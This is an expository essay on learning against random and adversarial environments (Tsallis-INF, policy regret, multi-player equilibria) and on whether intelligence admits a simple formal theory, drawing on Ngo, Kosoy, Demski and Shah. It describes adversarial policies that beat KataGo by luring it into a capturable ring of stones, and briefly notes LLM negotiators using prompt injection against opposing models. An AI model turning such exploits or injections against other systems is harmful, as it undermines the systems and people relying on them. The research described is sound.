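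Zimmert and Seldin prove that a single rule can do better. Their algorithm, also called Tsallis-INF, keeps an estimated total loss L̂ᵢ for each arm *i*. If it chooses an arm that had probability *w* and sees a loss ℓ, it adds ℓ/w to that arm's total. The other totals stay the same. For example, if an arm has a probability of 0.2 and a loss of 0.6, the algorithm adds 3 to its total a fifth of the time, which is 0.6 on average. The estimates are therefore right on average even for arms that the algorithm seldom tries. In round *t*, it chooses arm *i* with probability

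wᵢ = 4 / (η(L̂ᵢ − x))², with η = 2/√t,

where *x* is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose again that one of two arms loses 0.1 more per round and that the estimates are exactly right. The probability of choosing the worse arm is then about 22% in round 100, 0.8% in round 10,000 and 0.01% in round one million. For a gap of Δ, this probability approaches 1/(Δ²t) in round *t*. Each choice of the worse arm adds Δ to the loss, so the expected extra loss is about 1/(Δt) in round *t* and about (ln T)/Δ over T rounds. That is the best achievable rate for random losses. If an adversary makes the better arm worse, the estimated totals move back together and the probabilities even out, so the algorithm doesn't need to test for an adversary or switch strategies.

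Against any adversary, the algorithm's regret over T rounds with K arms is at most 4√(KT) + 1. For two arms and a million rounds, this is about 5,700. If the losses are random and the arms' mean losses differ by Δ = 0.1, another bound on the same algorithm gives about 750. After a billion rounds, the two bounds are about 179,000 and 1,050. A refined version comes within a factor of two of the best possible regret in the hardest random cases. The textbook *Online Learning* (2019) gives both guarantees in one theorem, with larger constants.

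Many real problems are partly random and partly hostile. Suppose an adversary can change otherwise random losses by at most 1,000 in total over the million rounds. The bound then rises from 750 to about 2,400, which is still less than half the fully adversarial bound. An agent with two modes would have to decide how much interference justifies switching permanently.

An agent that assumes losses are random can be misled even without an adversary. Suppose a driver has two routes. Route A is always faster than route B, but both are slow in rush hour. On a scale from 0 to 1, A's loss is 0 at quiet times and 0.9 in rush hour, while B's is 0.1 and 1. If 90% of the driver's trips on A were in rush hour and 90% of those on B were at quiet times, A's average loss is 0.81 and B's is 0.19, so the worse route looks much better. Tsallis-INF corrects for this by weighting each observation by how unlikely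 the choice was. Zimmert and Seldin constructed an environment where the gap between arms stays fixed while the general level of losses shifts. UCB1 and Thompson sampling had almost linear regret in it, but the regret of Tsallis-INF grew only logarithmically.

The same paper also uses a game to learn about something passive, a user's tastes. Suppose a search engine shows a user two rankings at a time, and the only feedback is which one the user prefers. In a method called sparring, two copies of a bandit algorithm each pick one ranking, and the copy whose ranking the user prefers wins the round. Even if the user's tastes are fixed, each copy faces a changing environment because the other copy is learning. Tsallis-INF has a guarantee in this setting, but an algorithm that could handle only random losses would not.

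Using one algorithm for both random and adversarial losses has some drawbacks. The guarantees are for pseudo-regret, which compares the agent with the arm that has the lowest expected loss, not with the one that turned out best. Zimmert and Seldin cite a proof by Auer and Chiang that no algorithm with the optimal pseudo-regret for random losses can also have the optimal expected regret against adversaries that react to its choices. Other researchers have shown that when the aim is only to identify the best arm, no algorithm achieves the best rates in both settings. So an algorithm designed for one setting can have an advantage, but the bandit results give little support to the idea that nature and opponents require fundamentally different designs.

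### Environments that react

Ordinary regret has a more serious weakness when an opponent reacts to the agent. Suppose an agent plays 100 rounds of the earlier prisoner's dilemma (3 points each if both cooperate, 1 each if both defect, and if only one defects, 4 for the defector and 0 for the other). Its opponent plays tit for tat, cooperating in the first round and then copying the agent's previous move. The agent earns 300 points if it always cooperates and 103 if it always defects.

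Yet the agent that always defects has no regret, and the one that always cooperates has a regret of 100. Regret compares the agent's actions with alternatives, holding the opponent's moves fixed. Against an opponent that cooperated 100 times, defecting every time would have earned 400 points. But no agent could have earned that many, because the opponent would have stopped cooperating after the first defection.

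Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, point out that an algorithm can exploit this definition by making the alternatives look bad. It only has to find an action that the opponent always punishes in the next round, whatever the agent does then, and keep repeating it. They propose policy regret instead:

policy regret = agent's expected total loss − total loss of the best fixed action, played from the start.

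The second term includes the opponent's reactions to that fixed action. In the example, using points lost instead of losses, the agent that always defects has a policy regret of 197, and the one that always cooperates has none.

A later paper, *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018), examines whether low policy regret implies low ordinary regret. Against tit for tat, it does not. Every time the agent cooperates, its ordinary regret relative to constant defection rises by one point, so it can keep that regret low only by nearly always defecting, which makes its policy regret high.

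Arora and colleagues prove that no algorithm can guarantee low policy regret against every opponent. For any first action that the agent chooses with some nonzero probability *p*, an opponent can set all later losses to 1 if the agent chose that action and to 0 otherwise. The agent then expects to lose about *p* per round forever, while any other fixed action would have lost nothing. Nothing the agent learns after the first round can reduce these losses.

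Learning becomes possible if the opponent has a limited memory, so that its reaction depends only on the agent's current action and the last *m* actions. The agent can then repeat one action throughout each batch of rounds and give an ordinary bandit algorithm only the batch's average result. Against tit for tat, a batch of 47 rounds of cooperation earns at least 2.9 points per round on average, while a batch of defection earns at most 1.1. The algorithm can therefore learn to cooperate, although an ordinary round-by-round comparison favours defecting.

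With EXP3, a bandit version of Hedge, Arora and colleagues obtain a policy regret of at most

(m + 1) · (7K ln K)^(1/3) · T^(2/3),

apart from smaller terms. For two actions, one round of memory and a million rounds, this is about 43,000, or 0.04 per round on a scale from 0 to 1. The matching batch length is about 47. They left open whether a better rate was possible. Dekel and other colleagues proved in 2013 that it isn't, apart from logarithmic factors, even if the opponent does nothing except charge the agent for switching actions.

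None of this requires the opponent to reason. A field reacts to past choices too, since it yields less after two years of the same crop. An opponent that plays from a fixed list of coin tosses doesn't react at all. An agent needs to know whether its environment reacts and for how long, and knowing whether the opponent can reason doesn't settle either question.

### Three players, or interests that partly agree

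Equilibrium play is no longer safe when a third player joins. Suppose three players each lay down a coin, and if one coin differs from the other two, its owner pays each of the others one coin. If all three toss fair coins, each breaks even on average, and nobody can gain by changing only their own policy, so this is an equilibrium. But two players can secretly agree to show the same randomly chosen side each round. The third player, still following its equilibrium policy, then differs from them half the time and loses an average of one coin per round.

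Two players can also lose the guarantee if their interests partly agree. Suppose two drivers meet on a narrow road, and each can keep left or right. Both keeping left is an equilibrium, and so is both keeping right, but the drivers can crash if each follows a different equilibrium. Two-player zero-sum games don't have this problem, because a player's strategy from any equilibrium guarantees that player the same value.

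Finding an equilibrium is also harder. Between 2005 and 2009, Constantinos Daskalakis, Paul Goldberg and Christos Papadimitriou, and separately Xi Chen and Xiaotie Deng, published proofs that computing a Nash equilibrium is PPAD-complete. Chen and Deng proved this even for two-player games. A typical PPAD problem is to find the end of a path in a huge network, given its start. Each point has at most one way in and one way out, so the path must end somewhere, but it may have exponentially many steps, and nobody knows a general method that is much faster than following them. It is also NP-hard to decide whether a game has an equilibrium that gives both players more than a stated payoff.

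When all players in these games use low-regret learning, the frequencies of their joint play still approach a coarse correlated equilibrium, in which no player would gain by committing to one fixed action in advance. For example, two drivers at a crossing might learn to take turns. But this result describes players who have learned together, so it doesn't explain how a newcomer could drive safely among strangers.

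Pluribus, a poker program that Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm presented in 2019, shows that a method can work well in practice without a theoretical guarantee. It learned six-player no-limit poker by playing against copies of itself, searched a few moves ahead during games, and beat elite professionals over 10,000 hands. Its method was designed for two players, and may have worked so well with six because poker gives players little opportunity to cooperate and its rules forbid collusion.

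Diplomacy, in which seven players negotiate alliances and then move at the same time, gave a different result. In 2021, Anton Bakhtin and colleagues trained a program, DORA, without any human data. It was superhuman at a two-player version, but in the seven-player game its style of play was incompatible with that of programs trained on human games. Meta's Cicero, from 2022, therefore planned with a model of how people play and talk. Over 40 online games, it scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top tenth of those who played more than once. Cicero had to learn about people from data, just as an agent learns about any other part of its environment.

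Guessing games show the same need on a small scale. Suppose everyone picks a number from 0 to 100, and the winner is whoever comes closest to two thirds of the average. In equilibrium everyone picks 0. But if the others average 36, the best guess is about 24, and a player who picks 0 will probably lose. Trencsenyi, Mensfelt and Stathis (2025), in *The Influence of Human-inspired Agentic Sophistication in LLM-driven Strategic Reasoners*, used guessing games to compare three designs: a simple game-theoretic model, a language model used directly as an agent, and a language model inside a traditional agent framework. They judged all three against human participants, the relevant standard for an agent that has to play with people.

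So the special design for opponents applies to fewer cases than proposed. Where interests are mixed, an agent may need a model of its particular opponents, which it can learn by much the same methods it would use to learn about nature.

### Programs for more than one kind of game

Several older programs already crossed the supposed boundary. DeepMind's MuZero, from 2019, used the same basic method for Go, chess, shogi and 57 Atari games, most of which it played with no opponent except the game's own fixed program. It matched AlphaZero at the board games and set a new record for average performance on Atari. MuZero used different settings for the board games and Atari, and used self-play only for the board games, but it learned a model and planned with it in the same way for both.

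Student of Games, which DeepMind researchers first described in 2021, combined AlphaZero's search and self-play with counterfactual regret minimisation. The same algorithm learned chess, Go, poker and Scotland Yard, a board game in which detectives hunt a hidden player. It beat the strongest openly available programs at poker and Scotland Yard but was weaker than the best specialised programs at chess and Go, so a design specialised for a game can still do better at it. All four games were two-player and zero-sum, so these results provide no evidence about natural environments.

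Self-play can also leave a strong agent easier to exploit than equilibrium theory suggests. Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program to beat KataGo, one of the best Go programs, by playing repeatedly against a fixed copy of it. In results published in 2022 and 2023, their attacker won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings. The attacker was poor at ordinary Go, but it won by luring KataGo into building a ring of stones that looked safe and then capturing the whole ring. A strong amateur learned the same trick and used it to win 14 of 15 games against a top program.

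In 2024, Tom Tseng and colleagues tested three defences: training KataGo on positions like those in the attack, training it repeatedly against new attackers, and replacing its neural network with one of a different type. Each defence helped against some known attacks, but newly trained attackers still won about 80% to 90% of their games against the defended programs.

A perfect equilibrium policy would have been immune to these attacks, so they don't refute the theory. KataGo failed because it misjudged whether a group of stones was alive, which depends on the board, not on what the opponent was thinking. Ordinary games rarely contain such positions, but an opponent can search for them and then steer every game towards one. Opponents differ from nature in this way, but the difference seems to call for more reliable learning and harder tests, not necessarily a separate kind of agent.

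General-purpose language models are a newer test of a single design, and by 2025 their results in games were mixed. In *PokerBench* (2025), Richard Zhuang and colleagues compared models' choices in 11,000 poker decisions with those of a program that approximates equilibrium play. GPT-4, the best model without special training, agreed with the program only about 54% of the time. In August 2025, Kaggle held a chess tournament for eight general-purpose models. OpenAI's o3 won the final 4–0, but the models played far worse than specialised chess programs. These results don't establish what newer models can do.

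Training against opponents may also help an agent solve problems that don't involve any. In *SPIRAL*, a 2025 paper, Bo Liu and colleagues trained a small language model by self-play on a simplified form of poker and found that its scores on mathematics problems improved. *Environments as a bottleneck in AGI development*, an essay, considers the possibility that most environments reward only narrow skills, in which case general intelligence may develop only in environments with special features. One such feature might be competition in which improving agents keep setting each other harder tasks. Opponents would then be part of how a single general agent learns.

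Negotiation is a harder case for any design that relies on the rules of a game. In a competition that Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues reported in 2025, people wrote instructions for language models, which then negotiated with each other more than 180,000 times. Warm agents did better on all the main measures, while dominant ones were especially good at claiming a larger share. Some agents also used prompt injection, which means writing a message that the other model treats as an instruction. An opponent that shares the agent's world can act on the agent itself in this way, and an equilibrium calculated from the official prices and payoffs gives no protection because it doesn't include such moves.

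## Does this rule out a simple formal theory of intelligence?

Agents that track their surroundings, plan for the worst case or learn by self-play have different guarantees under different assumptions. This could mean that intelligence is a collection of methods with no simple theory. Legg's lower bound seems to support this view, since a predictor that learns every sequence up to a given complexity must itself have about that complexity.

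People who work on AI safety have argued for years about whether to expect a simple theory. The wiki page *Something like realism about rationality* traces the phrase "realism about rationality" to Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher who used it in September 2018. It adds that the participants don't even agree on what the disagreement is.

### Momentum or fitness?

Ngo compared intelligence with momentum and evolutionary fitness. Momentum has a precise equation, mass times velocity. Fitness is just as important in biology, but no biologist can write down a simple formula for an organism's fitness, because it depends on the organism's whole body, its genes and its surroundings. A realist about rationality expects intelligence to be more like momentum, but Ngo expected it to be more like fitness, partly because the known examples (people, animals and neural networks) are all messy.

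He later put his doubt more strongly. One agent can be more intelligent than another even if there is no such thing as perfect intelligence, just as one whole number can be larger than another although none is the largest. Biologists can compare the fitness of real animals, but "perfect fitness" doesn't seem to mean anything. If perfect intelligence doesn't either, studying it may tell us little about the agents we will meet.

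Legg's theorem gives this doubt some support, because it implies that no computable predictor is best. AIXI is the best agent by its own measure, but it isn't computable.

Still, a limit can be informative even if nothing reaches it. Ngo himself mentions Einstein's thought experiments about ever higher speeds and Malthus's reasoning about unchecked population growth, which arguably helped lead to the theory of evolution.

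### A simple theory of complicated things

Kosoy replied that a theory can be simple even if everything it describes is complicated. A theory of which continents are possible, and which are likely, can be much simpler than an equation for the coastline of Africa, because it doesn't have to single out one continent on one planet. Similarly, a theory of all possible minds can leave out the many accidents of evolution in a human brain.

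She thinks such a theory can also take limits on computation into account, as long as it doesn't depend on a particular type of computer. For example, checking whether a text of *n* letters reads the same backwards takes about *n* steps on an ordinary computer, but on the order of *n*² steps on the simplest kind of Turing machine, which has to go back and forth along its tape. Both times are polynomial, so "polynomial time" is a natural limit for a general theory. More exact limits belong to a messier theory of particular machines.

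Kosoy compares a formal theory of intelligence to complexity theory, which classifies problems by the resources they require. A programmer who knows that a problem takes exponential time can look for small or special cases, even though complexity theory doesn't provide the best way to solve it. Kosoy also cites cryptography, which might have seemed too messy for theory in the 1960s. Cryptographers can now trace the security of many different protocols to a small number of well-studied conjectures.

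Another of Kosoy's arguments is less convincing. She says we should expect rationality to be simple because it is in a sense more fundamental than physics, since we need it to discover physics. Ngo answers that we can use mathematics to analyse noughts and crosses, although mathematics is much more complex than the game. Similarly, astronomers needed telescopes to discover the moons of Jupiter, but a telescope isn't simpler than the law that describes the moons' orbits. The coastline argument doesn't depend on this step.

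A general theory of intelligence may be simple but uninformative. Ngo suspects that it would yield only conclusions such as "agents achieve less when other agents oppose them". Some existing results are more informative. Hedge's regret bound holds however complex the environment is, and Neyman and Spencer found how much memory a player needs to predict a smaller opponent reliably. These results are short, exact and far from obvious. They describe how well an agent can do without predicting its individual actions, but Kosoy doesn't expect a general theory to predict those either, since she thinks this would require running the agent.

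### Starting from the ideal

Abram Demski, who co-wrote *Embedded Agency*, also considers rationality closer to fitness than to momentum, but he doesn't think this counts against looking for a theory. Fitness is part of the theory of evolution, which explains why so many different animals resemble each other, and biologists would want that theory even if it never gave them a formula for a bird.

He also disputes that research on the foundations of agency is about perfect rationality. He thinks researchers inherited this ideal from Bayesian decision theory and are trying to adapt it to agents that are part of the physical world. His main example is logical induction, which sets a standard that a computable reasoner can meet. He says AIXItl is a less successful attempt because it forces an uncomputable idea into a computable form without solving a new problem.

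Ngo doubts that this method can get far if the ideal itself makes no sense. But logical induction's criterion compares a reasoner only with traders of limited computing power, much as regret compares an agent with a list of experts. Such standards make sense even if there is no best possible agent. Demski admits, however, that logical induction still takes massive computing power, so it is not yet a theory of realistic agents.

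### Is the theory precise enough to build on?

Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, thinks a theory of rationality will be too imprecise to support many layers of further theories and machines. It might support conclusions one step away, as the theory of evolution explains why overusing antibiotics makes them less effective. People can build a search engine on top of logic gates because each layer in between is reliable enough that those working on the next can forget about it. For example, a programmer who writes "x + y" in the language Python can rely on getting the sum, but in C the result may be wrong if the numbers are too large, so the programmer has to keep the machine's limits in mind.

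Precision matters because the chance of failure grows with each layer of a design. If a design has ten layers and each works as assumed 90% of the time, independently of the others, all ten work only 35% of the time. If each layer works 99.99% of the time, all ten work 99.9% of the time.

One participant replied that engineers can build reliable things from unreliable parts if they know how unreliable the parts are. If a component gives a wrong yes-or-no answer 1% of the time, a majority vote of three such components is wrong only about 0.03% of the time, provided they fail independently. So a theory with known margins of error may be good enough.

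Shah doubts that theories of embedded agents will be precise enough to be useful. Results so far are mixed. The bound of Dong and colleagues is far too loose to explain why their agent did well at the service station, while the regret bounds for Tsallis-INF grow at the best achievable rate. The precise result is for a much simpler problem, roughly as Shah would predict.

Demski replies that computer security experts usually gain confidence in a system from an argument with only a few assumptions, each very likely to be true, rather than by trying to predict exactly what attackers will do. Shah answers that these assumptions have to be about the system people actually build, and that they are hard even to state if the theory is several layers away from that system.

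### Do better algorithms have to be more complicated?

A commenter in the same discussion disagreed with Kosoy, arguing that algorithms don't get simpler as they get better. His example was multiplying two *n* × *n* matrices, or tables of numbers. To get each entry of the product, you multiply the numbers in a row of the first matrix by the matching numbers in a column of the second and add the results. Computing every entry this way takes *n*³ multiplications.

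In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply matrices using fewer multiplications. If we cut each matrix into four blocks, the direct method multiplies eight pairs of blocks. Strassen's formulas use only seven block multiplications but more additions, and we can apply them again to each of the seven. For *n* × *n* matrices with *n* = 1,024, we can halve the size ten times, which takes 7^10, or about 282 million multiplications, instead of 1.07 billion. The number of multiplications grows like *n*^2.81. Later methods have reduced the exponent to about 2.37, but they are far more complicated.

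Kosoy replied that the direct method already runs in polynomial time and is good enough for most purposes. She allowed that there may be a fairly simple and effective algorithm for intelligence, or an endless series of better and more complicated ones that take a lot of resources to find. In either case, she thinks a theory should be able to define intelligence and describe how it depends on an agent's length and computing time.

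The commenter's generalisation isn't always true. To sum the whole numbers from 1 to a billion, a program can add them one at a time or calculate n(n + 1)/2, which is shorter and much faster.

For problems whose answers are easy to check, a short program can even be as fast as any complicated one, to within a constant factor. Levin search runs all programs at once, gives a program of ℓ bits about 2^−ℓ of the time, and stops when one produces a correct answer. Apart from the time for checking, it is therefore slower than the best program by only a constant factor, but that factor is about 2^1000 if the best program has 1,000 bits.

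In practice, speed tends to require complexity. *True Stories of Algorithmic Improvement* describes a test that multiplied two 1,000 × 1,000 matrices. A simple program with three nested loops took over two minutes, while a standard numerical library took about 0.04 seconds, making it more than 3,000 times faster. The essay attributes the difference partly to the programming language and largely to better algorithms. Most of the speedup can't come from a lower exponent in the running time, since Strassen's method, which has one, saves less than a factor of four at this size. Kosoy likewise expects that even if there is a simple algorithm for intelligence, a good version for any particular machine will need a lot of messy adjustments.

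The exchange supports the commenter's claim about programs and Kosoy's claim about theory. However complicated the programs become, they all calculate the same product, which can still be defined in one sentence.

### Definition, algorithm and account

A "simple theory of intelligence" could mean a simple definition of what an intelligent agent achieves, a simple algorithm that achieves it, or a simple account of how a given agent works.

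The lower bounds are compatible with a simple definition of intelligence. "From some point on, correctly predict every sequence with a complexity of at most *n*" is one line long for any *n*, although any predictor that meets this standard needs about *n* bits. Legg's theorem relies on such a definition. The Legg–Hutter measure is also one line long. It may be the wrong definition, since it ignores computing time, but the theorems don't rule out a better one of similar length.

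These results do count against a simple algorithm if it has to meet the definition in full. Legg also showed that for large *n* nobody can prove that a given predictor meets it. But a short program that learns can do well by less demanding standards. For example, one that looks for repeating blocks can learn a list of a million coin tosses if the list repeats.

But once that program has learned the list, an exact account of its predictions needs about a million bits, because anyone could use the account to reproduce the list. A rough account, such as "it found a repeating list and is playing it back," is still short. So a simple account of an agent that has learned a lot can describe how it works in general, but not everything it will do.

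In *Glass box learners want to be black box* (2025), the mathematician Cole Wyeth thinks a fairly short algorithm for intelligence is possible, but expects that it would learn and modify itself until it looked like noise. His reasons include Legg's theorem and the example of neural networks, which have short training procedures but are very hard to understand once trained. He also argues that if understanding is compression, an agent with deep knowledge will look random from outside, because a perfectly compressed file has no patterns left.

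Wyeth's argument about noise needs a qualification, because a trained network looks random only to someone who doesn't know how it was produced. Given the training data and any random numbers used, the short training program completely describes the network, but it doesn't explain how the network works.

One commenter on Wyeth's essay asks whether the source code of an intelligent program would contain facts such as "tyres are usually black". Code that did would be enormously complicated, because the world is. If the program had to learn such facts instead, its code could be short and readable, but this was already true of the language model GPT-3. *Giant (In)scrutable Matrices* similarly argues that neural networks are hard to understand mainly because of what they learn about, not how they are built.

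Wyeth also cites Manuel Blum's theorem that some problems have no fastest algorithm. For any program that solves such a problem, another is far faster on all but finitely many inputs. According to a comment on the essay, the faster programs save time by storing information about which other programs halt, and no general method could work out that information. Blum's problems are artificial, so although the theorem shows that an endless series of improvements is possible, it doesn't show that intelligence has one.

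Wyeth's own question was whether an elegant algorithm would be safe. He concludes that elegance alone guarantees little, because safety depends on the goal the algorithm pursues, and that goal isn't necessarily easier to determine when the program is short.

### Boxes that seem to solve the halting problem

Kosoy holds that a theory of intelligence should use nothing stronger than ordinary computation. The commenter who raised matrix multiplication asked her to imagine boxes, sold on every street corner, that predict whether any given program will halt and have never been caught making a mistake. The commenter asked whether an intelligent machine should consider the hypothesis that the boxes really solve the halting problem, which no program can do.

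Kosoy asked how anyone could know that the box is genuine. If its answer is that a program halts, we can run the program and wait for it to stop. If its answer is that the program never halts, waiting can only prove the answer wrong. However many tests the box passes, many other boxes would pass them too. She argues that no series of computable tests can make an agent's confidence approach 100% if the box is genuine and 0% if it isn't, although such a series exists for testing an ordinary computer.

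Another participant described a more convincing machine. It runs a program's first step in half a second, the next in a quarter, the next in an eighth, and so on, completing infinitely many steps in one second. If the program halts, we can inspect the machine's memory to see how many steps it took. He argued that it would eventually be unreasonable to keep insisting that the machine will one day make a mistake. Kosoy replied that a fake machine could report a number of steps with too many digits to read in full, and pass every check on the digits we did read. She accepted that we might very slowly become confident that the machine does something no program can, but she did not accept that we could know exactly what it does.

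An agent loses little predictive accuracy by leaving the genuine box out of its hypotheses. Suppose the box outputs whether each of the first million or so programs in a standard list halts, and *h* of them do. By the same counting trick as in Legg's predictor, a short program that contains *h* can compute all the answers. Since *h* takes only about 20 bits, Solomonoff's predictor has a total log-loss of at most about 14 nats on the million answers, plus a constant for the instructions. The LessWrong thread *polarized gamma rays and manifest infinity* contains a similar argument that this predictor does well whatever is inside the box, with the caveat that its success at betting would depend on the exact rules of the game.

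Solomonoff's predictor can do this only because it isn't computable itself. A real agent cannot calculate *h*, and running the programs could take more time than the agent will ever have.

An agent can, however, get good evidence that something exceeds its own abilities. Suppose the agent secretly chooses two 500-digit primes, multiplies them, and gives a box the product. The agent can multiply such numbers quickly but can't factor the results, so if the box keeps returning the right primes for new products, it must have a better method or far more computing power than the agent. Kosoy points out that an agent can check answers to much harder problems by questioning cleverly, especially if it can question two machines that can't communicate.

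*A Deductive Argument for Strong Emergence Based on The Halting Problem* (Murialdo, Céspedes and Cifuentes, 2025) discusses a way to verify answers to the halting problem without being able to derive them. According to a theorem from 2020, two computationally unlimited machines that share quantum entanglement but can't communicate could quickly convince an ordinary computer that a program halts. They would usually fail if the program doesn't halt. But no such test exists for every program that never halts, so Kosoy's point still holds for the box's answers that a program never halts.

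An agent's hypotheses should therefore allow for things it can't compute, but they don't have to describe how those things work. The hypothesis "the box's answers never contradict a calculation I have finished" is enough to make the box useful. It is an incomplete hypothesis of the kind that Kosoy later developed and discusses in AXRP's *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022). The same approach could work for a rival with more computing power than the agent, which the agent is far more likely to meet than a halting box.

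### How hard is it to find an intelligent program?

A simple definition of intelligence may have little practical use if programs that score well on it are too hard to find. In an earlier essay, *Computation complexity of AGI design*, Kosoy conjectured that finding the most intelligent program of a given length takes time exponential in that length. For programs of 100 bits, this could mean checking about 10^30 candidates.

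Kosoy measured the difficulty by Levin–Kolmogorov complexity, which adds a program's length in bits to the base-2 logarithm of its running time. If the lowest total for producing some object comes from a 100-bit program that runs for 2^50 steps, the object's complexity is 150. She guessed that intelligent programs have high complexity by this measure, though her reasons were suggestive rather than rigorous. Complexity theory seems to rule out a single efficient method for all problems, and an intelligent program would come close to being one, since we could give it any problem.

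Evolution produced intelligence with limited resources, and Kosoy suggested that it was extremely lucky to do so. In an infinite universe even very unlikely events happen somewhere, and only creatures who live where intelligence evolved can wonder about it. She proposed that a hard component arose by chance and natural selection then improved an easier one, which would explain why human intelligence appeared so quickly after that of other apes. A commenter objected that chimpanzees already show self-awareness and problem solving, so the lucky step must have come earlier. Kosoy conceded that she wasn't confident about when it happened, and later called her treatment of the luck argument badly oversimplified.

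Another commenter pointed out a possible loophole. A short program could output a second program that searches for an intelligent program when it starts, instead of doing the search itself. The second program would be easy to produce. Kosoy answered that her measure of intelligence accounts for computing time, so a program that spent a very long time searching before it could do anything would get a low score.

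She also accepted that an exponential problem can be manageable at the size that matters. Similarly, *Complexity no Bar to AI* disputes the claim that complexity theory will keep AI weak, arguing that this claim ignores constant factors, extra resources and the large returns a small advantage in intelligence can bring.

Kosoy concluded from the conjecture that people would probably have to copy parts of the human brain to build a general intelligence. Language models have since weakened that conclusion by becoming capable of a wide range of tasks without such copying. They don't refute the conjecture itself, because it concerns the best program of each length, and because the models learned from huge amounts of text written by people, so the search didn't start from nothing.

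### Agency compared with life

In *We are confused about agency*, Wyeth suggests that a theory of agency may look like biology. Living things share principles such as natural selection, mechanisms such as DNA, and thermodynamic limits, but their other mechanisms vary greatly. He thinks agents also solve common problems in similar ways under common limits, and that existing fields such as decision theory, game theory and learning theory already explain much of this. He believes expected-utility maximisation works well for ideal agents, but doesn't expect a very clean theory for agents with limited resources.

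One critic replied that flaws in a theory usually mean a better one can be found, and that a full theory of limited agents should become the theory of ideal agents as the limits disappear. Wyeth seems right to answer that this describes what such a theory would have to look like but doesn't show that one exists.

A different objection is that biology itself looked complete before it was. Biologists in 1900 knew about evolution but not about the networks of genes that control how an organism develops, so anyone who concluded then that no deeper principles remained would have been wrong. This is a good reason not to rule out a simpler theory of limited agents, though it gives no reason to expect one soon.

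Ngo now holds a view close to the realism he once criticised. In *Richard Ngo's Shortform*, he writes that the principles of agency are "scale-free", so that we can learn something about artificial agents from economics, sociology and politics, and vice versa. Some principles do carry over. Hedge's regret bound, for instance, is the same whether the learner is a person, a company or a program. Others depend on how many agents there are. For example, an equilibrium policy protects a player in a two-player zero-sum game, but not against two opponents who secretly cooperate.
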